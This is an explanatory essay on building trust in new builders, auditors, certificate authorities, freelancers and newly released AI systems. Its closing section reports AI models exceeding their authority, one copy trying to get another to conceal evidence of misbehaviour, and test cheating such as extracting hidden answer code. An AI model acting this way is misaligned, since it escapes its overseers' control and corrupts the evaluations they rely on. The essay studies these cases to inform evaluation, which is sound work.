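4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants over the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

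The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one. So the improvement didn't come only from the new system attracting firms that were already more honest.

These results show that the audits became much more informative. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they passed about 65% of readings over the limit under the old system and 14% under the new one. A report of compliance therefore multiplied the odds that a plant was within the limit by about 1.5 under the old system and about 7 under the new one.

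Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average reduction comes partly from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. Some false reporting also remained. Under the new system, auditors put 39% of plants just below the limit for smoke particles, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

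Still, this is good evidence that better incentives can repair much of the damage done when trustees choose and pay their own vouchers. But the incentives worked only because the colleges could find out within days whether an auditor had been right, and a licensing board can't find out that soon whether a builder's roofs will last.

### One party under many names

Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, who knew which audit firms they were dealing with, Paul often doesn't know who is behind an endorsement. If he finds forty warm reviews of a builder online, they might come from forty customers or all from the builder's brother. Such reviews could even be a bad sign, as TRUSTe's seal was, if dishonest builders are more likely to have them.

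Computer scientists call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman said to have many personalities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether computers on a network could prevent such an attack by themselves. A computer can't see who sends the messages it receives, so it can either test each identity directly or accept an identity because others vouch for it.

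One direct test is to set a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute. Someone with a computer a hundred times as fast can pass as a hundred people. If the puzzles go out at different times, an ordinary computer is enough, because it can solve them one after another under different names. The test works only if everyone has similar computing power and receives a puzzle at the same moment, which is unrealistic on a large network.

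Relying on vouching can make the problem worse. If the network accepts anyone whom three existing members vouch for, an attacker who gets three identities past the puzzles can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. Requiring ten endorsements only means he has to start with ten identities. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under extreme assumptions about how equal and how well coordinated the participants are.

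The basic form of EigenTrust is vulnerable to fake accounts because every account starts with an equal share of trust. Someone who opens 100 accounts on a network with 900 honest members starts with a tenth of the total. If those accounts rate only one another, none of that trust leaves the group. If only a few chosen members receive starting trust, the fake accounts have only what genuine members pass to them, but someone has to choose who receives it.

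Charging for identities probably makes an attack too expensive for someone who only wants to sell one bad kitchen. But it also costs honest newcomers money, and an attacker with more to gain will pay. In the XZ case, Lasse Collin faced perhaps only a handful of suspicious accounts, so a small fee would hardly have deterred whoever was behind them.

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. But the authority has to make sure that each party gets exactly one identity, and Douceur gives no method for doing that. Everyone on the network then depends on the authority to do its job.

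### DigiNotar and the policing of certificate authorities

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that the major browsers trusted by default. It also issued certificates for the Dutch government. In June 2011 an intruder got into its network, and in July he used its systems to issue certificates for websites he didn't control. One covered every address ending in google.com. Anyone who had that certificate and could redirect a user's traffic could pose as Gmail, and the user's browser would accept the certificate as genuine.

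DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it had found, but it missed the one for Google and told neither the public nor the browser makers. In late August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing him a warning. Chrome contained a short list of the authorities allowed to sign certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Most other browsers had no such list and would have shown no warning.

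Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm that investigated, counted at least 531 false certificates. It found that about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, had probably received the false Google certificate. DigiNotar's certificate servers had no antivirus software, and a single weak password gave access to all of them. DigiNotar had still passed the audits that browser makers required.

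The browser makers removed DigiNotar's root within days of the forum post. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, at first kept trusting the government's certificates at the government's request, then withdrew trust from those too. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September. Its customers had done nothing wrong, but they had to replace their certificates because browsers no longer trusted the company that had vouched for them.

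Browser makers have since policed the authorities much more closely. Common rules for issuing certificates took effect in 2012. Under a later system called Certificate Transparency, authorities submit each certificate to public logs that anyone can search. Since 2018, Chrome and Apple's Safari have rejected new certificates that don't carry proof of logging, and Firefox has done the same since 2025. The logs make false certificates much easier to discover, because a company can search for certificates that someone else has obtained in its name, so each authority now has, in effect, a public track record.

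Browser makers also act on that record. In 2018, Google finished withdrawing Chrome's trust from the certificates of Symantec, one of the largest authorities, after the company's repeated failures. In 2024 it announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, and in 2025 it announced the same for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. The authorities and browser makers have also agreed to shorten the life of certificates, so that a false one is useful for less time. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to reach 47 in 2029.

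The logs help only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that the company Cloudflare uses for a public service. Cloudflare had not given permission, and although the certificates were in the logs, it didn't find out until September 2025. Microsoft's software trusted Fina's certificates, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not.

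The threat of removal gives an authority a strong reason to choose better passwords and report break-ins quickly. The threat is less convincing for the largest authorities, because removing one disrupts many websites. Symantec's removal took more than a year. A skilled intruder can break into even a careful authority, so browsers also need ways to notice a false certificate and stop trusting it.

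### When the voucher has no experience either

Even an honest, competent and secure voucher can know too little about the trustee. If the trustee is of a new kind, the voucher has to reason from whatever seems most similar.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how vouching can fail. British authorities certified it in January 1952. It flew much higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure, and every flight stretched and relaxed the metal skin. The maker, de Havilland, had tested a section of cabin for this wear, and it survived more than ten times as many pressurisations as either of the two aircraft that later broke up in flight. But de Havilland had already used the same section for a strength test at much higher pressure. That test had stretched the metal at the weakest points, and nobody then realised that this made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal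 in an ordinary Comet.

The first of the two Comets broke up near Elba in January 1954. Engineers couldn't find the cause, so they modified everything they thought might be responsible, and the Comet returned to service in March. The second broke up about two weeks later. De Havilland's future already depended on the aircraft's safety, so it is hard to see how stronger incentives would have helped.

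Levy's discussion of trespassing suggests why such mistakes are hard to foresee. He notes that critics sometimes accuse experts of missing what makes a new case different from earlier ones, and that novices can't judge whether the accusation is right. Skills sometimes carry over to a new field, but only someone who knows that field can tell when they do. Even experts may lack that knowledge when the trustee is of a new kind.

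Suppose a builder offers to print Paul's house from concrete, which nobody in the country has done before. For ordinary houses, the licensing board licenses 90% of good builders and 20% of bad ones. There is a 50% chance that its examination works just as well for printed houses. If it doesn't, the board will license 90% of good and bad builders alike. The probability that it licenses a bad builder of printed houses is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. If Paul initially thinks the builder is 50% likely to be good, the licence raises that probability to 62%, compared with 82% for a builder of ordinary houses.

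More boards using the same examination would barely help. Endorsements from five boards would raise the probability to about 67%, and no number of endorsements could raise it above two thirds, because if the examination doesn't work for printed houses, all the boards would make the same mistake. The board's long record with bricklayers doesn't settle whether the examination works for printed houses either, since the record would be the same either way.

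Incentives can still help in a new relation. If the board has to pay for its mistakes, it has a reason to admit what it doesn't know and to endorse only what it has tested. A guarantor can also protect Paul's money without being a good judge of printed houses, provided it can pay when one fails. But the guarantor has no failure figures to set a price from, so it may charge a lot or refuse to cover the house. Compensation also can't help anyone killed by a falling roof.

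Paying the board for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would achieve little at first, because nobody could yet tell which of its endorsements were accurate. Finding out takes experience with the new kind of trustee, or at least a much more realistic test. After the second crash, investigators put a whole Comet in a tank of water and pressurised its cabin repeatedly to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, far fewer than de Havilland's test had suggested it could survive.

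## How new relations begin when neither ground is enough

Paul may have no record of the builder's work and be unable to judge anyone who vouches for her, and still hire her ten minutes after they meet. People can trust strangers before they have any experience of them. When Kramer surveyed business students who had never met before, they already trusted one another a good deal. In an experiment by the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, people often passed money to a stranger although they had no reason to expect any of it back.

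The management scholars McKnight, Cummings and Chervany tried to explain such findings in 1998, and *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust in Face-to-Face and Virtual Team Members* (Robert, Dennis and Hung, 2009) later built on their account, in which people bring trust with them from elsewhere. Paul has a general attitude to other people, formed by seeing them keep or break promises. He also puts the builder into a category, such as her trade or her home town, and trusts her as much as he trusts people of that kind. If she seems to belong to a group of his own, he will probably trust her more. Even an arbitrary group, based on shirt colour or random assignment, can be enough.

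Paul's general attitude is therefore a kind of track record of other people. It has the same role as the starting values *a* and *b* in Nina's estimate. His trust in a category is close to what Zucker called characteristic-based trust, and it may have very little to do with how the builder works. Robert and colleagues call such first judgements "often wildly inaccurate".

A two-stage study tested the account. Participants first read descriptions of prospective teammates and said how far they trusted them, before learning anything about their behaviour. At first, trust depended mainly on the participant's own disposition and on the teammate's category. Participants then learned how the teammates had acted in the past. Once they knew enough to judge a teammate's ability, integrity and goodwill, those judgements mattered most and the influence of the first impression declined. Participants also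 saw a greater risk of failure in teams that communicated electronically, which made them less willing to act on their trust.

So people seem to replace their early trust once they have something better to go on. But the participants were given information about behaviour, whereas Paul has to hire the builder to get it. If his first impression of her is too good, he will hire her and soon learn better, but if it's too bad, he won't hire her and so won't find out he was wrong. Good builders who belong to a category people distrust can therefore stay untried for years.

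### Does a stranger's word deserve belief?

Psychologists can explain why people trust strangers without showing that people are right to trust them. Burge and Foley think people often are right to, at least when a stranger tells them something they have no reason to doubt. Burge calls this the "Acceptance Principle" and doesn't think it depends on having found people reliable in the past. Foley says a speaker has "derivative" authority if the hearer has reasons to think she is well placed to know, and "fundamental" authority even if the hearer knows nothing about her.

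Goldman suggests that they hold this view partly because the alternative looks hopeless. Nobody has personally checked enough statements to infer that people usually tell the truth, and small children have checked hardly any. If people needed that kind of support to believe what others say, they would be entitled to believe very little.

Goldman isn't sure the alternative is so hopeless. Much of what a small child hears is about things in plain view, such as a cat or a toy under the piano. The child can see the cat and can see that the speaker is looking at it too, so she could reasonably conclude that people mostly talk about what they know. Goldman doesn't press the point, and he mentions an objection. Babies may work out what words mean by assuming that speakers are talking about what they can see. In that case, the child has already assumed what she is supposed to discover.

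His main reply is that evidence about the speaker matters a great deal even if Burge and Foley are right. Suppose a man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. He may well be entitled to believe what he hears. But if he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded, he loses any entitlement he had.

Burge and Foley can accept this example because their principles give way to reasons for doubt, but that limits how much the principles can help Paul. In the town where cheats keep changing their names, a third of the builders with new names are cheats, which is a strong reason for doubt. The principles also concern belief, while Paul has to decide how much money to risk. Even if he is entitled to believe a builder who says the wall can come out, he still needs to know whether she is 70% or 99% likely to be right.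 He can manage without that number only when a mistake would do little harm, as when he asks a stranger for directions.

### Small first jobs

In Coleman's condition, Paul can't raise p, the chance that the builder is trustworthy, without learning more about her. But he can lower L, what he could lose, by giving her a small job first. A small job may also have a large G, or possible gain, because if it goes well, he has found someone he can hire for years.

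Suppose that finding an honest builder would be worth 20 to Paul in the long run, and that a dishonest one would run off with whatever he risked on the first job. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the builder is honest, he can risk up to 0.1 × 20 / 0.9, or about 2.2. If he thinks the chance is 1%, he can risk up to about 0.2. As long as he thinks there is some chance that she is honest, a small enough first job is worth the risk.

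The economist Joel Watson reached a similar conclusion in *Starting Small and Commitment*, which models two partners who are each unsure whether the other can be trusted. They agree on the stakes, then each decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and each partner soon reveals whether they are trustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can come to cooperate however little they trusted each other at first.

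In practice, there is a limit to how small the first job can be, because some of the effort is the same whatever its size. Paul has to show the builder round and explain what he wants, which takes as long for a shelf as for a cupboard. If he thinks she is almost certainly a cheat, a job worth 0.2 doesn't justify the afternoon he would spend on it.

He also has to decide how fast to raise the stakes. Suppose a swindler earns nothing from honest work, and there is a 90% chance after each job that there will be another. She will wait only if the next job would let her take more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times what she could take now. If Paul raises the stakes by no more than 11% each time, she has no reason to wait, so she cheats on the first job, when he has the least to lose. But at that pace it takes 29 further jobs to get from 1 to 20. If the chance of another job is 99%, he can raise the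 stakes by only about 1% each time, and he needs about 300 jobs. Starting small therefore catches impatient cheats much more easily than someone as patient as Jia Tan, who worked on XZ Utils for more than two years before adding the backdoor.

Starting small can also show whether someone is competent. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models firms that are considering a large project with a supplier in a developing country. A firm can begin with a trial order or a pilot project to find out whether the supplier could handle the large one. AI developers do something similar when they release a new model to a few customers first. A supplier who delivers 100 good shirts may not be able to deliver 100,000, so how much a trial shows depends on how closely it resembles the real project.

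Friedman and Resnick found slow starts less efficient than dues, but in their model people learn nothing about skill or character from a trial. In real relations, that information may well be worth the delay. The delay mostly burdens newcomers who can't live on small jobs until someone offers them a large one. Starting small also doesn't help with work that can't be divided, such as taking out the wall between Paul's front rooms.

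### Entry fees and bonds

A community can also charge for names. If players in Friedman and Resnick's model stay ten periods on average, each has a 90% chance of remaining for the next period. A player who cheats gains 1 but needs a new name if she remains, so a fee of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, is enough to deter her. Veterans can then cooperate with newcomers from the start. Unlike dues, a fee wastes nothing, because it only transfers money.

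The community could divide the fees among its members, so someone who stayed an average time would get her fee back. But people who expected to leave early would still lose by joining, and others might stay only to collect the payments. Giving the fees to charity would avoid these problems with payouts, but nobody would get anything back.

The larger difficulty is that a fee doesn't hurt everyone equally, so there may be no fee that keeps out cheats and still lets poor players in. Friedman and Resnick consider a community in which money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. To deter a wealthy player from cheating, the fee would have to be about 111. A poor player can earn only 10 in her whole stay, so she wouldn't join. If the fee were low enough for her, a wealthy player could cheat, pay it again and hardly notice.

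A bond is easier on honest newcomers than a fee, because a newcomer loses it only if she misbehaves. She still has to find the money, and someone has to decide whether she misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees for the internet of their day partly because many users distrusted any central authority. A bond makes it safer to rely on the newcomer, but she has to trust whoever holds it. An employer who holds it has a reason to complain about good work so that he can keep the money. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) mentions this danger and adds that bonds may damage morale and that courts won't enforce large penalties for poor work.

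### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one such name in a given community and keeps the person's real identity secret. People can still use ordinary names, but everyone else defects against those who do. Using the special name therefore commits someone to keeping her record, so others can safely cooperate with her from the start. Newcomers can join on the same terms whether they are rich or poor.

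The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope. A newcomer writes her chosen name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't asked before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet inside, which the newcomer can then use to prove that her new name is her only one. Computers can do the same with encryption. The newcomer should wait a while before using the name, since otherwise the intermediary could guess that the latest name to appear belongs to the latest person who asked.

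This would help honest beginners in Paul's town a great deal, because the 50 cheats could no longer come back each year under new names. If one genuine beginner in twenty were a cheat, Paul could risk up to 19 times what he stood to gain from hiring a beginner, compared with twice under free names. But he still couldn't tell from a beginner's new name whether she could lay a tile.

The system shuts out anyone who can't prove their identity, and a cheat may still get extra names by borrowing other people's identities. It also makes it hard for people to leave a mistake behind. This hardly matters in Friedman and Resnick's model, because players punish a defection for one period and then forgive it, but real clients may not do the same. The more activities a single name covers, the more a bad record in one can hurt its owner in the others.

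### How vouching gives way to a record

Paul can't learn from any of these devices what to expect of a particular newcomer. If he finds an endorsement he has some reason to believe, he can start with it and gradually replace it with his own experience.

Suppose he knows that about 90% of jobs by licensed builders go well. He can treat the builder's licence as if he had already watched ten of her jobs, nine of them good. Paul is a landlord with many flats, and over the next few years he gives her 40 real jobs, of which 30 go well. His estimate is now

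(9 + 30) / (10 + 40) = 39/50 = 0.78.

This is an average of the 90% that the licence suggested and the 75% that he saw for himself, with one fifth of the weight on the licence and four fifths on his experience. If three quarters of her jobs had gone well from the start and continued to do so, his estimate would have changed as follows:

| Jobs Paul has seen | Good jobs | His estimate | Weight on his own experience |
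|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 86% | 29% |
| 40 | 30 | 78% | 80% |
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 98% |

The number of jobs the licence counts as should depend on how much licensed builders differ from one another. Ten is about right if their success rates typically lie about nine percentage points from the average. If they typically lie only three points from it, the licence is much stronger evidence about any one builder and should count as about 100 jobs. Paul's estimate after the same 40 jobs would then be 86%, because a record so far below the average would more probably be due to bad luck. If he isn't sure that the board is any good, he should count the licence as fewer than ten jobs, and his own experience will outweigh it sooner.

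The licence influences Paul most before the first job, when he has nothing to check it against. Even a fairly weak endorsement can matter a lot then, because without it he might never hire the builder and so never start his own record of the builder's work.

### Who pays for the first record?

Online labour markets are a good place to study first jobs because the website records every application, job and rating. Most of the evidence below comes from oDesk, later called Upwork, where employers hire remote workers around the world. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Stanton and Thomas report that only 10% of people who first applied for work on oDesk between August 2008 and December 2009 ever got a job. Of those who did, 70% found a second. Part of this gap must arise because employers choose the better applicants first, so it doesn't show how much a first job helps.

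Pallais argues that employers hire too few beginners even when they judge them correctly. Suppose trying out a beginner costs an employer 5 on average, after counting whatever useful work she does. One beginner in four turns out to be good, and once a public rating shows this, her later work creates an extra 30 in value. Trying out a beginner is therefore worth doing, because it creates 7.5 on average and costs 5. But other employers can see her rating and will compete to hire her, so most of the 30 goes to her in higher wages, and the employer who paid the 5 gets little of the benefit.

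The beginner would pay the employer to take her on, but she usually can't. oDesk didn't allow wages below zero, and most employers elsewhere have to pay a minimum wage. The employer could recover more of the cost of taking her on if no one else knew how good she was, because he could then keep her for less than she was worth. Making her record public lets strangers use it, but it also gives the employer less reason to create it.

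To measure the value of a first record, Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs on oDesk. She hired 952 people at random from the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less. Everyone who did any work got a public rating from one to five, based on their performance. Half of the 952 were eligible for only a short, friendly comment. The other half could get a comment that also reported their speed, their accuracy, and whether they had met the deadline and followed instructions. The university's ethics committee allowed these detailed comments only for workers rated at least four.

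Pallais then followed everyone's other work on oDesk for two months:

| | Not hired by Pallais | Hired, short comment | Hired, detailed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners who found other work | 12% | 30% | No significant further gain |
| Beginners' average earnings | $10 | $27 | No significant further gain |
| Experienced workers who found other work | 55% | 53% | 69% |
| Experienced workers' average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

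An ordinary rating from Pallais nearly tripled beginners' earnings but had no measurable effect for people who already had a record. The cause seems to have been the rating rather than the job itself. While people were doing the work, other employers could see that Pallais had hired them but not yet how she rated them, and they were no more likely to get other jobs than people she hadn't hired. Their prospects improved in the week after the ratings appeared. They also worked for fewer than eight hours on average and received no training, so they can't have learned much.

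The experiment also shows why employers were cautious. About 18% of those Pallais hired never returned the file or logged any hours. Another 5% charged for their time but returned nothing, and of those who returned the file, 30% got more than a third of the entries wrong. An employer with a deadline might reasonably prefer someone with a record.

The people Pallais hired might have taken jobs from others, so these results alone don't show that employers hire too few beginners. She therefore compared types of work on oDesk that her experiment had affected to different degrees. Employment rose and wages fell in the more affected types relative to the others, and she estimates that the gains to the whole market exceeded the cost of the experiment. These market-wide findings are less certain, because she didn't choose the types of work at random and the estimate depends on further assumptions.

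Testing beginners would be a cheaper way to help them. Otto Kässi and Vili Lehdonvirta studied an online freelancing site where workers who passed a skill test could display a certificate. In *Dr Otto Kässi*, an Oxford Internet Institute interview about the research, Lehdonvirta says that one more certificate raised a worker's earnings by an average of 8.9% over the next two weeks. Taking a test doesn't make workers more skilled, so the gain presumably came from employers' greater confidence in them. After about eleven certificates, another one made no difference to earnings.

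Certificates did least for beginners, who most needed help. Workers who already had a few jobs behind them gained most, by winning better-paid projects. An earlier paper on the research, *Do digital skill certificates help new workers enter the market?*, reports that certificates raised the value of projects by up to 10% and their number by no more than 0.03. It still concludes that certificates play some role in helping beginners, and suggests that stricter tests would help them more. In the interview, Lehdonvirta says that certificates didn't help complete newcomers at all. Pallais's figures are consistent with this, since the beginners in her sample had passed an average of 2.7 of oDesk's skill tests, yet few of those she didn't hire found work.

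Lehdonvirta thinks this is because a test measures skill but can't show that someone is reliable. One of Pallais's results seems to support him. Workers whose comments mentioned a missed deadline earned $35 less over the next two months, but comments about poor speed or accuracy had no clear effect. However, the deadline came first in the comment, and on most profiles employers had to click to read the rest. Test results may also be easy to fake. On oDesk, nobody checked whether a worker had taken the test herself or how many times she had tried.

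Some beginners found someone to vouch for them who could judge more than their test scores. Stanton and Thomas (2014), in *Landing The First Job*, studied more than 1,100 small agencies that had formed on oDesk, to its managers' surprise. Experienced workers usually founded them and brought in beginners they knew offline, often from the same city or university. A beginner's profile showed the agency's name and the combined rating of all its past and present members. Employers still chose and supervised each worker themselves.

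The data covered 83,029 new workers outside the United States, of whom 10,751 belonged to an agency when they first applied for a job. Agency members were at least 75% more likely than similar independent workers to find any work, and their first hourly wage was about 20% higher. This advantage faded as employers learned more about the workers. Good ratings raised the wages of experienced independent workers by 10% but those of agency members by only 3%, and workers with similar ratings ended up earning similar wages whether or not they belonged to an agency. As in Paul's calculation, vouching mattered most at the start, and a track record then took its place.

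Stanton and Thomas, unlike Pallais, couldn't assign workers at random, so agency members may have been better in ways the data didn't show. Employers might have noticed this even without the agency's name. But some workers joined an agency after they had started applying for jobs. As soon as its name appeared on their profiles, they asked for higher wages, but their chance of getting a job still rose. It is hard to see what else could have changed so suddenly.

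Agencies also avoid the problem Pallais identified, because they can share the benefit of a beginner's first record. According to oDesk's own research, they typically took 5% to 6% of a member's wages. They also risked their reputations, since a bad worker's ratings stayed permanently in the agency's combined score. An agency that got a bad rating became much more likely to stop taking on new members.

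The arrangement makes it hard for members to leave their agency. The head of the agency can delete all the ratings a worker earned there, which would make the worker look like a beginner again. More than 97% of members stayed with their agency for their whole time on oDesk. But if members could take their ratings with them, agencies would have less reason to find and vouch for beginners.

Beginners who don't know the head of an agency get none of this help. Some will need an employer willing to lose money on a first job, or someone else to cover the loss. Pallais spent less than $17 on each person she hired, and mentions internships and hiring subsidies as ways to lower the cost to employers elsewhere. Agencies can't remove the need for such help, because a new agency usually needs a founder who has already done well on the site, and someone had to hire that founder before she had any ratings.

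## The track record of a newly deployed AI system

Paul rents out many flats and wants an AI system to read his tenants' messages, book repairs and pay the invoices. The developer released it only last week, but Paul can find several records that seem relevant. Other people have used the same model since its release, and many more used an earlier version. The developer has sold AI systems for years. A friend uses the new model to draft her emails and is very pleased with it. Paul has to work out which of these records are evidence of how the system would handle his money.

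### Whose record is it?

A builder brings much the same skills and habits to every client, but an AI system's behavior depends on its instructions, tools and permissions as well as on the trained model. Paul's friend never gave the model access to her bank account, so it could not have paid a false invoice. Her experience is good evidence of how the model writes, but very weak evidence of how it handles payments.

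Safeguards around a model also affect its record. OpenAI tested how often its model GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. Astra did so 89% less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional confirmation and automated review reduced these outcomes for both models, so a customer who turns those safeguards off can't count on the better results.

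The same goes for Paul's own supervision. If he checks every payment for six months and nothing goes wrong, he has a record of the model and himself working together. Unless he noted each payment he refused, he can't tell how the model would have done alone, and when he stops checking, he is in a new relation with it.

The developer's record mostly shows how carefully it tests its models and whether it admits and fixes their faults. Paul should care about this because he will depend on the developer when something goes wrong, much as Nina depended on the builder to come back and fix the leak. But a careful developer can still release a model with a fault it missed.

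### From one version to the next

The main reason for carrying a track record over to a new version is that the new version is often only a modest change from the old one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reasoned this way about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had evaluated GPT-5 and concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to automated AI research or to models that spread copies of themselves without permission. METR found no changes relevant to those dangers in what the new model could act on, in its architecture or in what its training rewarded, so it kept its conclusion, though it also took new measurements of the model's abilities.

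Paul can't make this comparison himself because he sees only a new version number, which could mean a small correction or a model trained from scratch.

Behaviour can also change a great deal between versions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, and OpenAI reports 0% for Astra. Anyone who judged Astra by Sol's record would have been much too pessimistic on this point, or much too trusting if the change had gone the other way. The 0% is the developer's own figure, and how much it rules out depends on the number of runs. By the rule of three, 100 clean runs would still allow a rate of 3%.

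Paul could use the old version's record as a starting estimate, as he did with the builder's licence. The less success rates typically differ from one version to the next, the more tasks that estimate should count for. Even a record of a million tasks might count for only ten or a hundred tasks by the new version, because a longer record gives a more exact success rate for the old version but doesn't show how much the new version's rate differs. So Paul should give the old record some weight, but let even a fairly short record of the new version outweigh it.

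Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, doubt that past dealings with a language model are a safe guide at all. They argue that such a model imitates what people would write, which doesn't guarantee that it will do the same thing next time. For example, it might book someone a flight home from one conference after the last session, but choose a flight on the last morning of the next conference because the ticket is on sale.

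This is too strict a standard for a track record. Builders are inconsistent too, and Nina's estimate depends only on the proportion of good jobs staying about the same. But the example shows how a success can mislead. After the first trip, the traveller would naturally conclude that the model understood why she was going. A human assistant who booked the right flight probably would have understood, so one good booking by a person is better evidence about the next.

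### Many copies, one record

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and what any copy does is evidence about all of them. Copies of a popular model could complete 30,000 jobs in a day, while a builder would need 1,500 years to complete that many.

Most of those tasks will be common, however. Suppose people send the model a million requests a day, of which ten involve paying an invoice for more than £50,000. After 30 days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in ten million for requests overall, but one in a hundred for large invoices. The record is therefore shortest for the requests on which Paul could lose the most.

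A long record can also cover the wrong kind of work. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, give a hypothetical example with two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One has done 500 debugging jobs, 92% of them successfully according to automated tests. The other has done only 50 debugging jobs but also 30 security audits, 85% of which human experts judged successful. A customer needs an audit of a program that controls $10 million. A single overall score would favour the agent with 500 jobs, so Chishti and colleagues would keep a separate record for each kind of task and give more weight to results that experts have checked.

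The paper's choice of agent seems right, but ignoring the debugging record completely is probably too strict. Finding faults in code is part of both jobs, and the paper has no data on how far skill carries over. Even for the better candidate, starting from a uniform prior, 30 audits with an 85% success rate justify risking only about five times the possible gain.

Copies of a model also share its faults. Human assistants have different blind spots, so a false invoice that fooled one might not fool the next. If a certain wording fools one copy, it will probably fool the others, and a fraudster who discovers it can try it on every landlord who uses the system. Until then, the copies' clean record is very weak evidence of how they would handle that wording.

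One reported failure can warn every user, and the developer can correct all the copies of the model at once, which it couldn't do with a hundred human assistants. But Paul sees only his own dealings with the system. He learns about other people's dealings only if they or the developer tell him, so for him the model's long record is mostly reputation.

### Who has a reputation to lose?

The builder treats Nina well partly to get more work. The developer has a similar reason to treat Paul well. If its model pays false invoices and the news spreads, the developer may lose customers for all its models, and it can't easily avoid that by renaming the next one.

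This reasoning applies much less clearly to the model. A model doesn't keep what Paul pays, and its developer may replace it within months even if it behaves well. The copy that handles his invoices may retain nothing about him afterwards. Developers can train a model to avoid conduct that would damage its reputation, but then Paul is relying on the training, and the prospect of losing his business gives him no further assurance. Even a model that pursued its own aims might gain little from a good reputation that outlasted it.

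Reputation also deters only misconduct that someone is likely to notice. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI told METR about incidents during the model's use inside the company, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Paul therefore can't assume that a model under pressure to look good will respond by behaving well, though the incidents don't show that this model cared about its reputation.

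The developer's incentives also fail to prevent some faults. A fault that costs each of 10,000 customers £5 may never become news. And a developer may badly want its model to be safe but not know how to make it safe, as happened to de Havilland with the Comet airliner.

Chishti and colleagues suggest that agents put up money and lose it if they do poor work. The money would belong to the person or company running the agent, so they would bear the loss. This could still help Paul if they responded by supervising the agent more closely or refusing work it couldn't do.

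### Tests as a substitute record

Testers can give a model hundreds of tasks before any customer relies on it, including situations that rarely come up in ordinary use. If few requests involve large invoices, a tester can set up an imaginary bank account and send the model 3,000 large invoices, some of them false. Because the account is imaginary, no one loses money when the model makes a mistake.

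The results are useful only if the testers can agree on what counts as a success. METR had trouble with this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

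METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, it means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

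| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

Suppose an inspector gives a builder ten trial jobs. She does six properly, botches one, and gets the other three past him by finding out in advance what he will check. Her success rate is 60% if the three count as failures, 90% if they count as successes, and 86% if he leaves them out. If those three were the hardest jobs and he leaves them out, he knows very little about how she handles hard jobs. METR lost all its data on several of its most informative long tasks this way.

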